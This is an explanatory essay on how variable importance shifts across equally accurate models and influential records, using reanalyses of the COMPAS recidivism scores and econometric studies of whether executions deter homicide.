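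The comparison is a drop-one-variable importance, so similar error without race shows that an analyst doesn't need race to predict the score, not that the score makes no use of race's proxies. Rudin and colleagues make half of this argument themselves when they point out, against ProPublica, that an accurate model using race is no proof that COMPAS depends on race. By the same reasoning, an accurate model without race is no proof that it doesn't. (Fisher and colleagues took up the problem directly by computing the range of reliance on race and sex across all such models.)

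The drop in error is also more important than it looks. All four models had lower error with race included, as did all four for the violent score. The paper gives no margins of error, but with several thousand defendants, a 4 percent change in squared error would be hard to attribute to chance. For the linear model, the squared error falls by about 0.0125. If race were a single yes/no variable that split the defendants in half and had no correlation with the other inputs, that fall would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups. On the general curve, a defendant's score falls by the same amount over four years of age before 33. That gap is modest, but it could change the label of a defendant whose score is near the boundary between two labels.

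Rudin and colleagues ran the same comparison for age to check whether the curve had captured all of its effect. Dropping age from the linear model raised the error from 0.562 to 0.565, which they took as a sign that it had. Dropping race raised the error by 0.011, nearly four times as much. Both changes are small, but by this measure race was more strongly related than age to the part of the general score that the curve did not explain.

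If a few records had shifted the age curve, the claim about its exact shape would change, but the comparison between models with and without race probably would not. Age was also an input to these models, so the boosted trees could correct for an error in the curve. The linear model could correct only for an error that was linear in age.

What about ProPublica's own regression? Rudin and colleagues reran it on their version of the data and again got a large race coefficient, 0.521. They argued that the three age bins could easily have produced it. But the rerun used the same three bins, so it doesn't show how much of the coefficient would disappear with the curve in their place. The closest thing to that test is the linear model of the remainder, which does include the curve, and there race still improved the prediction. The age bins are a real flaw in ProPublica's analysis, and they may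 well have inflated the race effect. The evidence does not show that they created all of it. (The preprint had described the flaw incorrectly, as an assumption that the effect of age was linear, and the published version corrected this.)

Rudin and colleagues also showed that age alone can produce racial disparities. They considered a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate, the share of people it flagged among those who were not rearrested, was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. So the gap in error rates that made headlines doesn't require the score to use race or any proxy for race other than age. Whether a court should accept a disparity that comes through age is a separate question, which they argue is easier to debate when the formula is public.

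### Inputs that outsiders could not see

The general score draws on 26 items besides the two ages, and Rudin and colleagues could compute four of them. For the violent score, they could compute 11 of 26. They had no answers to the questions about drugs and alcohol, or about work and education, such as whether a school had ever suspended the defendant or how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage. These missing answers are the inputs most likely to act as proxies for race independently of criminal history.

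They added race to the models because it might stand in for these missing answers, but race is a crude substitute for 22 separate items. If a questionnaire answer has a large effect on the score but varies a great deal within each racial group, adding race to the model picks up very little of that effect. The small improvement in the table reflects the average difference between groups, so the score could still rely heavily on answers about jobs and schooling.

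The company replied through two of its researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, whose objections appear in the rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula in the practitioners' guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a hint that they were right about the curve, and pointed out that the supposedly informal description was an equation. They have the stronger argument here, because if the company does transform age before weighting it, a careful reader of its guide would have got the age effect wrong.

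Jackson and Mendoza made one of the company's stronger points, which was that the models "without age" still contained age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. Dropping age should therefore raise the error only slightly, whether or not age mattered. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues said they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not find one. That doesn't really answer the objection, because age at first arrest could carry information about current age without having a separate effect.

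Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. In the original paper, the criminal history items predicted the remainder poorly, so Rudin and colleagues said that the score seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. When they recounted using arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal history showed a clearer lower edge, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal the dependence. The apparent importance of criminal history therefore changed with how it was counted, even though the defendants and scores were the same.

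The dispute also concerned the size of the questionnaire. Critics often say that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier article, equivant said that most of these items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agreed in the rejoinder that the violent score uses at most 26 items, and asked why the company collects the rest.

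The missing inputs also affect an earlier estimate of how much age matters. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin partly reconstructed the violent score with a linear model. According to the summary of their results in *Breaking open the "black box"* (Sawyer, 2018), about 60 percent of the score was attributable to age, and 18-year-olds scored twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. The model's seven inputs, including race, together explained 72 percent of the variation in the score.

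Rudin and colleagues object that this method assumes a straight-line effect of age and attributes to age some of the effect of any missing input correlated with it. For example, if younger defendants are more often out of work, a model without employment data will attribute part of the effect of unemployment to youth. The 60 percent could therefore be too high, or too low if the straight line misses the steep fall at young ages. Both reconstructions found that age matters a great deal, using different methods, so that broad finding is more believable than the exact percentage.

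Someone with the full formula and the questionnaire answers could quickly settle most of the dispute over whether race influences COMPAS scores. According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS already has access to the risk variables and the scoring logic. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider the scores even though defendants don't have this access.

### Errors in the records

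This dispute was mainly about the assumed shape of the age effect and missing inputs, not a swapped record. But the records do contain mistakes, one of which affected about a thousand people.

Barenstein found the error by plotting the dates on which the county had scored defendants. ProPublica collected arrest data up to the end of March 2016 and wanted to follow everyone for two years, so its two-year dataset should have excluded anyone scored after 1 April 2014. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either been followed for two years or been arrested again within two years. People scored after the cut-off could therefore be included only if they had been arrested again, and 998 were. Including them raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Many researchers had used this dataset to study fairness without noticing the error.

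Correcting the mistake barely changed ProPublica's headline comparison. The false positive rate uses only people who were not arrested again, so removing the 998 people left it at 44.8 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. But the score's predictive value, the share of people labeled medium or high risk who were arrested again, fell from 61 to 52 percent.

Barenstein did not rerun the race regression, but its sample has the same problem, since 2,809 of the 6,172 defendants (45.5 percent) had reoffended. The rerun by Rudin and colleagues helps because they rebuilt the data from the raw records and left out anyone without two full years of follow-up. The table compares some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

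| Input | ProPublica, 6,172 defendants | Rerun, 5,759 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.477 (0.069) | 0.521 (0.073) |
| Under 25 | 1.308 (0.076) | 1.445 (0.071) |
| Over 45 | −1.356 (0.099) | −1.489 (0.130) |
| Female | 0.221 (0.080) | 0.124 (0.085) |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 (0.011) | 0.155 (0.007) |

The race coefficient persisted after the correction and rose slightly. Larson and colleagues had also reported, with some surprise, that women were 19 percent more likely than men to get a higher score. In the rerun, the coefficient for sex fell by only 0.1, but this was enough to make it indistinguishable from zero. The effect of a prior offence fell by over 40 percent, far more than sampling noise would explain. The two teams had counted prior offences separately, so the difference probably comes from how they counted.

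The data also contain uncorrected errors. Larson and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 percent had the wrong criminal record attached, usually because of a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth. At that rate, about 230 people in the regression sample would have the wrong record. Wrong records make priors a noisier measure of criminal history, so the regression adjusts less fully for criminal history. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, and some of that difference could then end up in the race coefficient. The scores may also contain mistakes. Rudin and colleagues list people who had long records but the lowest possible violent score, including one with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges. They suspect that someone entered the wrong inputs or left them out.

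A few bad records matter much less than these problems. Northpointe had found overlapping time periods for some defendants in ProPublica's analysis of how soon people reoffended. ProPublica confirmed the error in four cases out of 10,985 and said that excluding them would not change its results. That check did not involve the race regression, but a rough calculation suggests that four bad records would hardly change it either. Removing a typical record shifts a coefficient by about the coefficient's standard error divided by the square root of the sample size, which is 0.0009 for race. Removing four typical defendants would leave the race coefficient between 0.47 and 0.48.

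## How much importance varies across equally accurate models

An analyst can get a different answer about race from the same Broward County data by choosing a different model. Rudin, Wang and Coker predicted the part of the COMPAS scores that age did not explain almost as well without race as with it, so accuracy gave little guidance on which model to believe. Fisher and colleagues addressed this by asking how much and how little any good model of the score could rely on race.

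### Model class reliance

"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" proposes model class reliance (MCR), the range of a variable's importance across all good models of a given type. The analyst picks the type of model, a reference model and a margin $\varepsilon$. The good models form the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$, which contains the models of that type whose error exceeds the reference model's by at most $\varepsilon$. For each good model $f$, the variable's importance is measured by the reliance value $\text{MR}(f)$, the model's error with the variable shuffled divided by its ordinary error.

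MCR runs from the lowest of these values to the highest:

$$\text{MCR}(\varepsilon) = \Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{MR}(f)\Big] .$$

If the top of the range is close to 1, no accurate model relies much on the variable, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is well above 1, every accurate model has to use it. A wide range that starts at 1 is harder to interpret, because some accurate models don't use the variable and others depend on it heavily.

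Fisher and colleagues can't measure infinitely many regressions one by one, so they search for the lowest and highest reliance within the margin. They find the model that minimizes a weighted sum of its ordinary error and its error after shuffling. Each solution rules out some combinations of accuracy and reliance for every model of that type, and they adjust the weights to close in on the two limits. This works for linear and kernel regressions, but they left neural networks as an open problem.

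### The range for race and sex

For COMPAS, they predicted the violent recidivism scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants, not their later arrests. They shuffled the variables in two blocks, one containing race and sex and the other containing age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony. Their models were kernel regressions, which give similar predictions for similar people and can fit curved relationships, such as the effect of age. They used 500 defendants to fit the reference model and to set the margin, at 10 percent of the cross-validated error. They then measured the models' reliance on each block using the other 2,873 defendants.

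| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after dropping the block and refitting, divided by error with it | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every good model relied more on age, priors and the felony charge than any good model relied on race and sex. The separation is less clear when sampling error is included, because the bootstrap intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73. The bootstrap resampled the 2,873 defendants but kept the reference model and the margin fixed, so the intervals leave out some variation.

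Examining only the reference model would have greatly understated how much a good model might rely on race and sex. Shuffling these two variables raises the reference model's error by only 9 percent, but it could raise the error of other good models by as much as 56 percent.

### What follows for a secret formula

The range for race and sex starts at 1.00, so a model can predict the violent score well without using either. Consistent with this, dropping both and refitting the model lowered the error on the held-out defendants by 6 percent. With only 500 training records, the extra inputs may have added more noise than information. Like the earlier comparison of models with and without race, this result doesn't establish whether COMPAS depends on race.

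The top of the range is more useful because it sets an upper limit on reliance. That limit applies to COMPAS only if at least one accurate kernel regression relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. Fisher and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it is weaker than assuming they guessed the right formula. But outsiders can't check it without the questionnaire answers, for which race is only a crude substitute.

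The ratio also can't measure COMPAS's own reliance, because COMPAS predicts its own scores without error, which makes the denominator zero. The cap makes more sense as a description of the best possible prediction of the score from the recorded variables.

Fisher and colleagues tested the method in simulations by fitting straight-line models to data with a curved relationship. With moderate curvature, the MCR intervals still covered the true importance when ordinary bootstrap intervals from a single model began to miss it. With more curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. The MCR intervals were also typically two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

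### How race trades off against criminal history

Separate ranges do not show how the variables depend on one another. In the arrests example with correlation 0.99, a margin of 2 percent gives arrests and convictions the same range, starting at no importance. No good model can ignore both variables, although the two ranges read separately might suggest that one could.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) records how much each good model relies on every variable. Each model becomes a point in a space with one axis per variable, and the points together form the cloud. In a plot of two variables, a downward-sloping edge means that models that rely less on one variable have to rely more on the other to stay as accurate.

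Dong and Rudin's map for criminal justice covers 7,214 Broward County defendants and six yes/no variables, including race, being under 20 and having any prior crime. The outcome is reoffending within two years. The map therefore shows how much race is needed to predict reoffending and can't show how COMPAS works, although they present it as a response to ProPublica's claim about COMPAS scores.

Some good logistic regressions did without race, and others did without age, without sex or without criminal history. Shuffling race raised the error of a good model by at most about 5 percent, compared with about 13 percent for criminal history. In the models that relied most on race, shuffling criminal history raised the error by only 2.5 to 7.5 percent. Race therefore tended to matter more when criminal history mattered less, though the trade-off was slight. No such trade-off appeared between criminal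 history and age. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off between race and criminal history, but sex was more important than age in the trees and less important than age in the regressions.

The slope is slight and comes from a random sample of good models, so it is suggestive at best. Barenstein also found 998 people wrongly included in the same two-year file, and removing them could change the map.

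### Different predictions for the same person

Models that are about equally accurate can also make different predictions for the same person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) searched all linear classifiers for ones nearly as accurate as the best on 5,380 records derived from ProPublica's data. The inputs covered age, sex, criminal record and charge, but not race. The best classifier was wrong about rearrest for 32.7 percent of the training records. They found another, with at most one percentage point more error, that gave 17 percent of people a different prediction. For 44 percent of people, at least one classifier within that margin gave a different prediction from the best one.

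The weights changed too. In the best classifier, being in the youngest age group had a weight of 0.5 and having at least two priors had a weight of 16.4. In the alternative that changed the most predictions, the weights were 7.7 and 7.4. Two analysts who each used one of these models would disagree about whether youth matters much.

At the same margin, the choice of model changed the prediction for between 4 and 53 percent of people across eight American criminal justice datasets. In the data on violent rearrest, it changed the prediction for 72.9 percent of Black defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants.

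These figures depend on an exhaustive search. For each person, Marx and colleagues looked for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with various penalties, they found conflicting predictions for only 10 percent of people. Agreement within a collection of models is therefore poor evidence that all good models agree.

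Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement in a newer study of a prison system, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They built 78 scoring systems of similar accuracy from the records behind RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia use, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction 91 percent of the time, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78. The full set of good models might disagree more, because the searches for models were time-limited and every system had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering the risk for an adverse factor.

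The weights in those 78 systems still varied a great deal. Models that agree on predictions therefore don't necessarily rely on the same variables, so an analyst who cares about importance has to check it directly.

### When the range itself changes

MCR removes the dependence on one model, but analysts still calculate it from one dataset. Donnelly and colleagues used Monk 3, an artificial test problem, to show how much the choice of dataset can matter. Each record has six variables, and $X_2$ is one of the three that determine the outcome. The outcome is 1 if $X_5$ is not 4 and $X_2$ is not 3, or if $X_5$ is 3 and $X_4$ is 1, except that about 5 percent of the outcomes are deliberately wrong.

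The models were decision trees, with a penalty for complexity added to the error. The margin was 0.05, or about six mistakes in 124 records. Across the 500 bootstrap samples, the number of good trees ran from ten to more than ten thousand, and the range of importance for $X_2$ also changed. Importance here is the added error, so 0 means no reliance. In one sample the range was −0.1 to 0.33, and an analyst with that sample would conclude that a good tree can ignore $X_2$. In another sample the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree depended on $X_2$.

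The narrow range misses the true importance of $X_2$. If all combinations of the variables are equally common, shuffling $X_2$ raises the error of the true rule by about 0.27, which is inside the wide range but below the entire narrow one. An analyst with the narrow range would correctly conclude that $X_2$ matters but overestimate how much, and could not detect the mistake from the width of the range.

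Donnelly and colleagues found the same problem with newly generated data. They generated 50 datasets from each of four artificial processes. In all three processes with random noise, at least one variable had importance ranges from different datasets that did not overlap. Their remedy, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), combines the good models from many bootstrap samples.

### Is the margin arbitrary?

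All these results depend on $\varepsilon$, which the analyst chooses. Fisher and colleagues used 10 percent of the error, while Marx and colleagues emphasized one percentage point. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses 15 percent because it was a "stabilized midpoint" among the values tried. The table shows how much the choice can affect the arrests example. It gives the range of permutation importance for arrests among all linear regressions within the margin. The best model's value is 2 in every row.

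| Margin, as a share of the lowest error | Range if arrests and convictions are uncorrelated | Range at correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 1% | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| 2% | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0 to 8.0 |

Without correlation, the error margin hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.99, widening the margin from 0.1 to 2 percent changes the conclusion from "every good model uses arrests" to "a good model can ignore them". *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for small margins, the average model in the set uses up almost the whole margin as the dataset grows. An average over the set then mostly describes models that are barely accurate enough to be in it.

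Marx and colleagues respond by plotting the result for every margin, so that readers can see where the conclusion changes. For a reader who wants to know whether a model needs race, the conclusion changes at the margin equal to race's drop-one-variable importance. That number is more informative than a range at one chosen margin.

Another reply is to tie the margin to sampling error. Marx and colleagues suggest making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a formula for widening the margin by an extra amount $\varepsilon_n$. For errors between 0 and 1, the chance of leaving out any of $C$ truly good models is at most

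$$C\,e^{-2n\varepsilon_n^2} .$$

With 10,000 good models and a tolerated chance of 5 percent, the extra amount is 3.4 percentage points for 5,380 records and 22 points for 124 records, which is more than four times the margin in the Monk 3 experiment. A set that wide would miss few good models but include many bad ones.

Significance tests have a similar weakness, because when there are few test records, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) counts models as good if a test finds no significant difference in their performance. Accuracy among its medical imaging models differed by up to 16 percent within a set, yet the tests found almost no significant differences.

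*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) separates uncertainty about which models are good from the choice of margin, the loss of accuracy treated as negligible. For a list of candidate models fixed in advance, it constructs an inner set that should contain only good models and an outer set that should contain all the good ones. The stated confidence holds for every margin at once, so an analyst can choose a margin after seeing the results at all of them without weakening the guarantee. That choice remains a judgment about the use of the model.

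### Larger classes of models

The choice of model type matters as much as the margin, but computing limits restrict that choice. According to the overview in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), exact lists of good models are available for relatively simple types, such as rule lists and decision trees. For linear and additive models, researchers can search for particular properties of the set without listing every model in it. For more complex models, they mostly rely on samples, which usually recover only part of the set.

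The most recent progress has been on decision trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set of equally accurate trees with orders of magnitude less time and memory, and regularly recovers almost all of it. Earlier exact methods required analysts to split continuous variables into yes/no categories first. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, which would help with a variable like age, since much of the dispute arose because ProPublica divided it into three bins.

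Collecting good models is also becoming feasible for regressions with many variables. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects 1,000 good models for a simulated problem with 1,000 correlated variables. Each model uses about ten variables. Variable 599 appeared in place of its neighbour, variable 600, but the two had similar importance scores across the collection, which suggests they were nearly interchangeable.

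Approximate methods are better at estimating averages than ranges. Missing a few models out of thousands barely changes an average, but each end of an MCR range can depend on a single model, and a search that misses that model will produce a range that is too narrow.

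## Executions and homicide: a finding that rested on one percent of the data

Economists tested whether executions in a state reduce its homicide rate by using the oldest importance measure, a regression coefficient, and advocates cited it to Congress and the courts. The estimated importance of executions depended on about 1.1 percent of the records. This is a different source of instability from the one in the Broward County data, where the importance of race depended on which good model an analyst chose.

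An earlier finding on deterrence had a similar problem. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich analyzed national figures and concluded that each execution saved about eight lives. *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (Donohue and Wolfers, 2006) recounts how Passell and Taylor then showed that this result relied heavily on 1963 to 1969, when executions fell to zero and homicides rose. When they ran Ehrlich's model on 1935 to 1962 alone, they found no deterrent effect.

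### The state-by-year studies

Executions resumed in 1977, after the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Gregg v. Georgia*, and some states used them far more than others. From the late 1990s economists tried to learn from these differences. Each record in their data was one state in one year, and a typical regression looked like this:

$$\text{homicide rate}_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \gamma\,E_{it} + \delta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

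Here $E_{it}$ measures executions in state $i$ and year $t$, and $X_{it}$ holds other inputs such as unemployment and the age of the population. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for permanent differences between states, and $\tau_t$ accounts for nationwide changes in each year. The coefficient $\gamma$ therefore depends only on whether a state's homicide rate fell, relative to its own average and the national trend, when its executions rose. A negative $\gamma$ suggests deterrence.

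Several studies found that executions deter homicide. Naci Mocan and Kaj Gittings estimated in 2003 that each execution prevented five homicides and that each commutation of a death sentence caused five more. Paul Zimmerman estimated that each execution prevented 14. Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd used county data instead of state data and estimated 18. But Katz, Levitt and Shustorovich found no robust effect, and doubted that there could be one when the execution rate on death row was only twice the rate of death from accidents and violence among American men.

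### Eleven records out of a thousand

In *New Claims about Executions and General Deterrence* (2005), the statistician Richard Berk reanalyzed the Mocan and Gittings data. He matched each state's homicides in each year from 1978 to 1997 with its executions the year before, which gave him 1,000 state-years.

| Executions in the year | State-years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 859 |
| 1 | 78 |
| 2 to 5 | 52 |
| More than 5 | 11 |

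Eight of the eleven state-years in the bottom row are from Texas.

Berk fitted flexible curves to see where any effect occurred. After he adjusted for permanent differences between states, the curve was flat from zero to five executions, which covers 99 percent of the records, and fell only beyond that. The relationship disappeared when he dropped the eleven extreme records. A straight line fitted to all the records had a marginally significant negative slope, which he attributed to "forcing a linear relationship and capitalizing on a very few extreme values".

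In one test, he left Texas out and randomly reassigned the execution counts among the 980 records from the other 49 states, so that executions had no real connection to homicide. As expected, he found no relationship. When he added the 20 genuine Texas records, a negative slope appeared. A national analysis can therefore show deterrence even when executions are unrelated to homicide in every state but one.

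The same thing happens in Dezhbakhsh and Shepherd's 2006 regression, which covers all 50 states from 1960 to 2000. Adjusting for state, year and the other inputs removes almost all the variation in executions from nearly all the records. The most influential record is Texas in 1997. Without it, the slope is still negative but much less significant, and without any Texas records, the slope is close to zero.

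### Why one record can set a slope

A standard formula gives the change in a regression coefficient when an analyst deletes record $i$. For a regression with one input it is

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})\,e_i}{(1-h_i)\,S}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{S},$$

where $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ is the coefficient without the record, $e_i$ is the record's distance from the fitted line, and $S$ is the sum of $(x_j-\bar{x})^2$ over all $n$ records. The quantity $h_i$ is the record's leverage, which depends only on the inputs and can't exceed 1. With more inputs, the formula still works if $x_i-\bar{x}$ becomes the part of $x_i$ that the other inputs don't predict, with $S$ and $h_i$ recalculated to match.

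Suppose there are 100 state-years. Ninety have no executions and nine have one, and the average homicide rate is 8 per 100,000 in both groups. The last record has 20 executions and a homicide rate of 6. Because the distances are squared, this record contributes 388 of the 401 in $S$. Its leverage is 0.98, compared with 0.011 for a record with one execution.

| Change to the last record | Slope (homicide rate per execution) |
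|---|---|
| None | −0.098 |
| Delete it | 0 |
| Homicide rate of 10 instead of 6 | +0.098 |
| Executions capped at 5 instead of 20 | −0.30 |

The entire slope comes from one record, and the slope's sign depends on whether that state's homicide rate was low or high that year. Deleting a record with one execution and a homicide rate 2 points below the line would change the slope by less than 0.004. Capping the extreme value, a common way to limit the influence of outliers, makes the slope three times as steep because the same drop in homicide is spread over fewer executions.

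An analyst who hunts for outliers by looking for records far from the line would miss this one. It lies only 0.04 from the line, because the line has to pass close to it. (When several extreme records support one another, as the Texas years do, deleting them singly can miss the problem too, and there are now algorithms that search for the most damaging small set.)

Deleting the extreme record would be right if it were a typing error, but Texas really did carry out those executions, and extreme records like this one contain most of the information about the slope. In the example, deleting the record makes the standard error of the slope about seven times as large, assuming equally noisy homicide rates. A flat line through the remaining 99 records is then compatible with anything from no deterrence to quite a lot of it. The same is true of Berk's flat curve. His deletions show that the estimate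 depended on Texas and a few other state-years, which is enough to reject the claim of a national average effect, but they can't show that executions don't deter homicide.

### The threshold argument

There is a respectable argument for keeping the extreme records. *Deterrence versus Brutalization* (Shepherd, 2005) proposed that executions have two opposing effects. Each execution sets an example of killing as a response to a grievance, which makes murder more likely. Executions also deter murder, but only after a state has carried out enough of them to convince potential murderers that it is serious. On this view, the curve should be flat at low numbers of executions, and the few records with many executions are the evidence for deterrence.

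Shepherd re-estimated the county model with data from 1977 to 1996, allowing the effect of executions to differ by state. Among the 27 states that executed anyone, she found deterrence in six, no effect in eight, and an association between executions and more murders in thirteen. She estimated that the threshold for deterrence was about nine executions in a state over the twenty years.

| Executions, 1977–1996 | Fewer murders | No effect | More murders |
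|---|---|---|---|
| More than nine | Texas, Florida, Georgia, South Carolina | Missouri, Alabama | Virginia, Louisiana, Arkansas |
| Fewer than nine | Delaware, Nevada | 6 states | 10 states |

Deterrence appears in four of the nine states above the threshold and two of the 18 below it, which somewhat supports Shepherd's claim. But if the six deterrence results were spread at random across the 27 states, four or more would fall above the threshold about 7 percent of the time. Shepherd also estimated the threshold from the same data, which makes a split like this easier to find.

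In Virginia, executions were estimated to increase murders, yet the state should be among the clearest examples of deterrence if murderers respond to how likely a state is to carry out a death sentence. Virginia executed 37 people, one fewer than Florida, and carried out 36 percent of its death sentences, compared with 16 percent in Texas and 5 percent in Florida. Some of the state estimates are also hard to believe. The estimate for Utah is 175 extra murders per execution, but the state had well under 100 murders a year at the time.

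In the Daily Journal's *The Case for Deterrence*, Berk called the threshold paper "fatuous" and said that without Texas there was no deterrent effect at all. "Fatuous" is too harsh on the idea, which is coherent and could be true. But a threshold that matters mainly in Texas looks the same in these data as anything else that reduced homicide there in the 1990s.

### Changing the denominator changes the influential states

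Berk used raw counts of executions, which gives his critics grounds to object. Mocan and Gittings had instead divided the executions in a year by the number of death sentences six years earlier, to approximate a condemned prisoner's risk of execution. Mocan and Gittings (2010), in *The Impact of Incentives on Human Behavior*, tried to make their own result disappear by using lags of four and five years, using other denominators, and dropping Texas, California, or both. Most of the estimates remained negative and significant, as they did when Virginia, Arkansas and Louisiana were dropped one at a time.

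Dropping Texas therefore does not overturn this version of the result, but dropping Virginia, Arkansas and Louisiana together makes the effect of executions statistically insignificant. Some loss of significance is expected, because these three states have the highest execution risk. It is harder to explain away that executions increase murder in the same three states in Shepherd's model. Both studies reported deterrence on average, but they disagree about whether it happens in the states that most affect one study's result.

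The result also depends on the six-year lag. Mocan and Gittings chose it because the average wait between sentence and execution was about six years, but for prisoners executed between 1984 and 1997 the average was closer to nine. The coefficient is still significant with a lag of seven years, but not with eight, nine or ten. Mocan and Gittings have a fair reply to critics who use no lag, since hardly anybody is executed in the year of sentencing. But nobody knows how potential murderers judge the risk of execution, so theory can't settle which lag is right.

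Good models disagree here, as they did in the COMPAS studies, and the estimates are also unstable because of a few records. Each measure of execution risk gives extreme values to different state-years, so changing the measure can change which records determine the coefficient. To handle the disagreement between models, Cohen-Cole, Durlauf and colleagues weighed many specifications together instead of picking one. According to the abstract in CJLF's *Death Penalty Deterrence*, a collection kept by a legal advocacy group, they found the evidence for deterrence weak, though "not nonexistent".

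### Errors that more records would not fix

Donohue and Wolfers reran most of the main studies and also found ordinary mistakes in the analysis. Homicide rates in one state in successive years are not independent, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence makes the standard errors too small. Nyhan reports in *Death penalty deterrence* that when Donohue and Wolfers applied the usual correction to the estimate of 18 lives saved per execution, the confidence interval ran from 119 lives saved to 82 lives lost.

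That estimate also relied on a doubtful assumption. To avoid confusing the effect of executions on murder with the effect of murder on executions, Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd had used only the part of execution risk that they could predict from police and court spending, prison admissions and the Republican vote. This works only if those factors affect murder only through the risk of punishment, which is implausible for police spending. When Donohue and Wolfers applied the method to states with no working death penalty, five of six versions produced significant estimates of deterrence there too.

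They also compared the United States with Canada, which has executed nobody since 1962. The two countries' homicide rates rose and fell almost together for decades, including during the American moratorium of the 1970s, when the rise in murders had looked like a consequence of stopping executions. They concluded that the death penalty does not have a large effect on homicide, but they could not tell whether the effect is positive or negative. The United States had 16,503 homicides and 65 executions in 2003, and any effect of so few executions on the number of homicides is easily lost in ordinary year-to-year variation.

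### Texas, month by month

In a 2009 paper, Land, Teske and Zheng studied only Texas, explaining that just 1 percent or so of state-years had six or more executions. They used monthly figures from 1994 to 2005, when Texas was executing nearly two people a month. Their best-fitting model estimated about 2.5 fewer homicides after each execution, in the first and fourth months. Another model suggested that some of those homicides were only postponed, which cut the reduction to about 0.5 over a year.

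Brandt and Kovandzic (2015), in *Messing Up Texas*, traced the larger figure to Land and colleagues' decision to analyze the change in homicides from one month to the next. That is the right approach for a series that wanders without returning to a trend, but it creates false patterns in a stable series. One unusually violent month appears as a rise followed by a fall, and in purely random data successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. Brandt and Kovandzic tested the Texas series and judged it to be stable around a trend. When they used the original counts and included the prison population and unemployment, the effect of executions was less than half the published figure and indistinguishable from zero. They warn that their own results are also sensitive to the choice of model.

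The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) had already explained why a better Texas series might not be enough. From 1990 to 2008 the correlation between executions and homicides in Texas was −0.68, but homicide rates in California and New York followed much the same path under very different policies. Looking at short periods after each execution reduces this confounding, but it can't distinguish prevented murders from delayed ones. Longer periods make that distinction easier but increase the confounding.

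The Council's committee concluded that existing research can't show whether the death penalty lowers the homicide rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged, and recommended against using that research to decide the question. The committee went further than Berk's reanalysis by including studies that don't depend on Texas and by rejecting findings of no effect as well as findings of deterrence.

### In Congress and the courts

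In 1976 the Solicitor General, Robert Bork, cited Ehrlich's estimate to the Supreme Court in *Gregg*. Justice Stewart wrote that there was no convincing evidence either way, but he also called the death penalty "undoubtedly" a significant deterrent for many murderers. It is hard to say how much Ehrlich's estimate influenced that claim.

Shepherd brought the later studies to Congress in April 2004, when she testified to a House subcommittee considering the death penalty for terrorist acts. She said that each execution deterred between 3 and 18 murders and that the modern economic studies were unanimous. But her threshold paper, published the next year, implies that in most states that execute people, executions either cause murders or have no effect on them.

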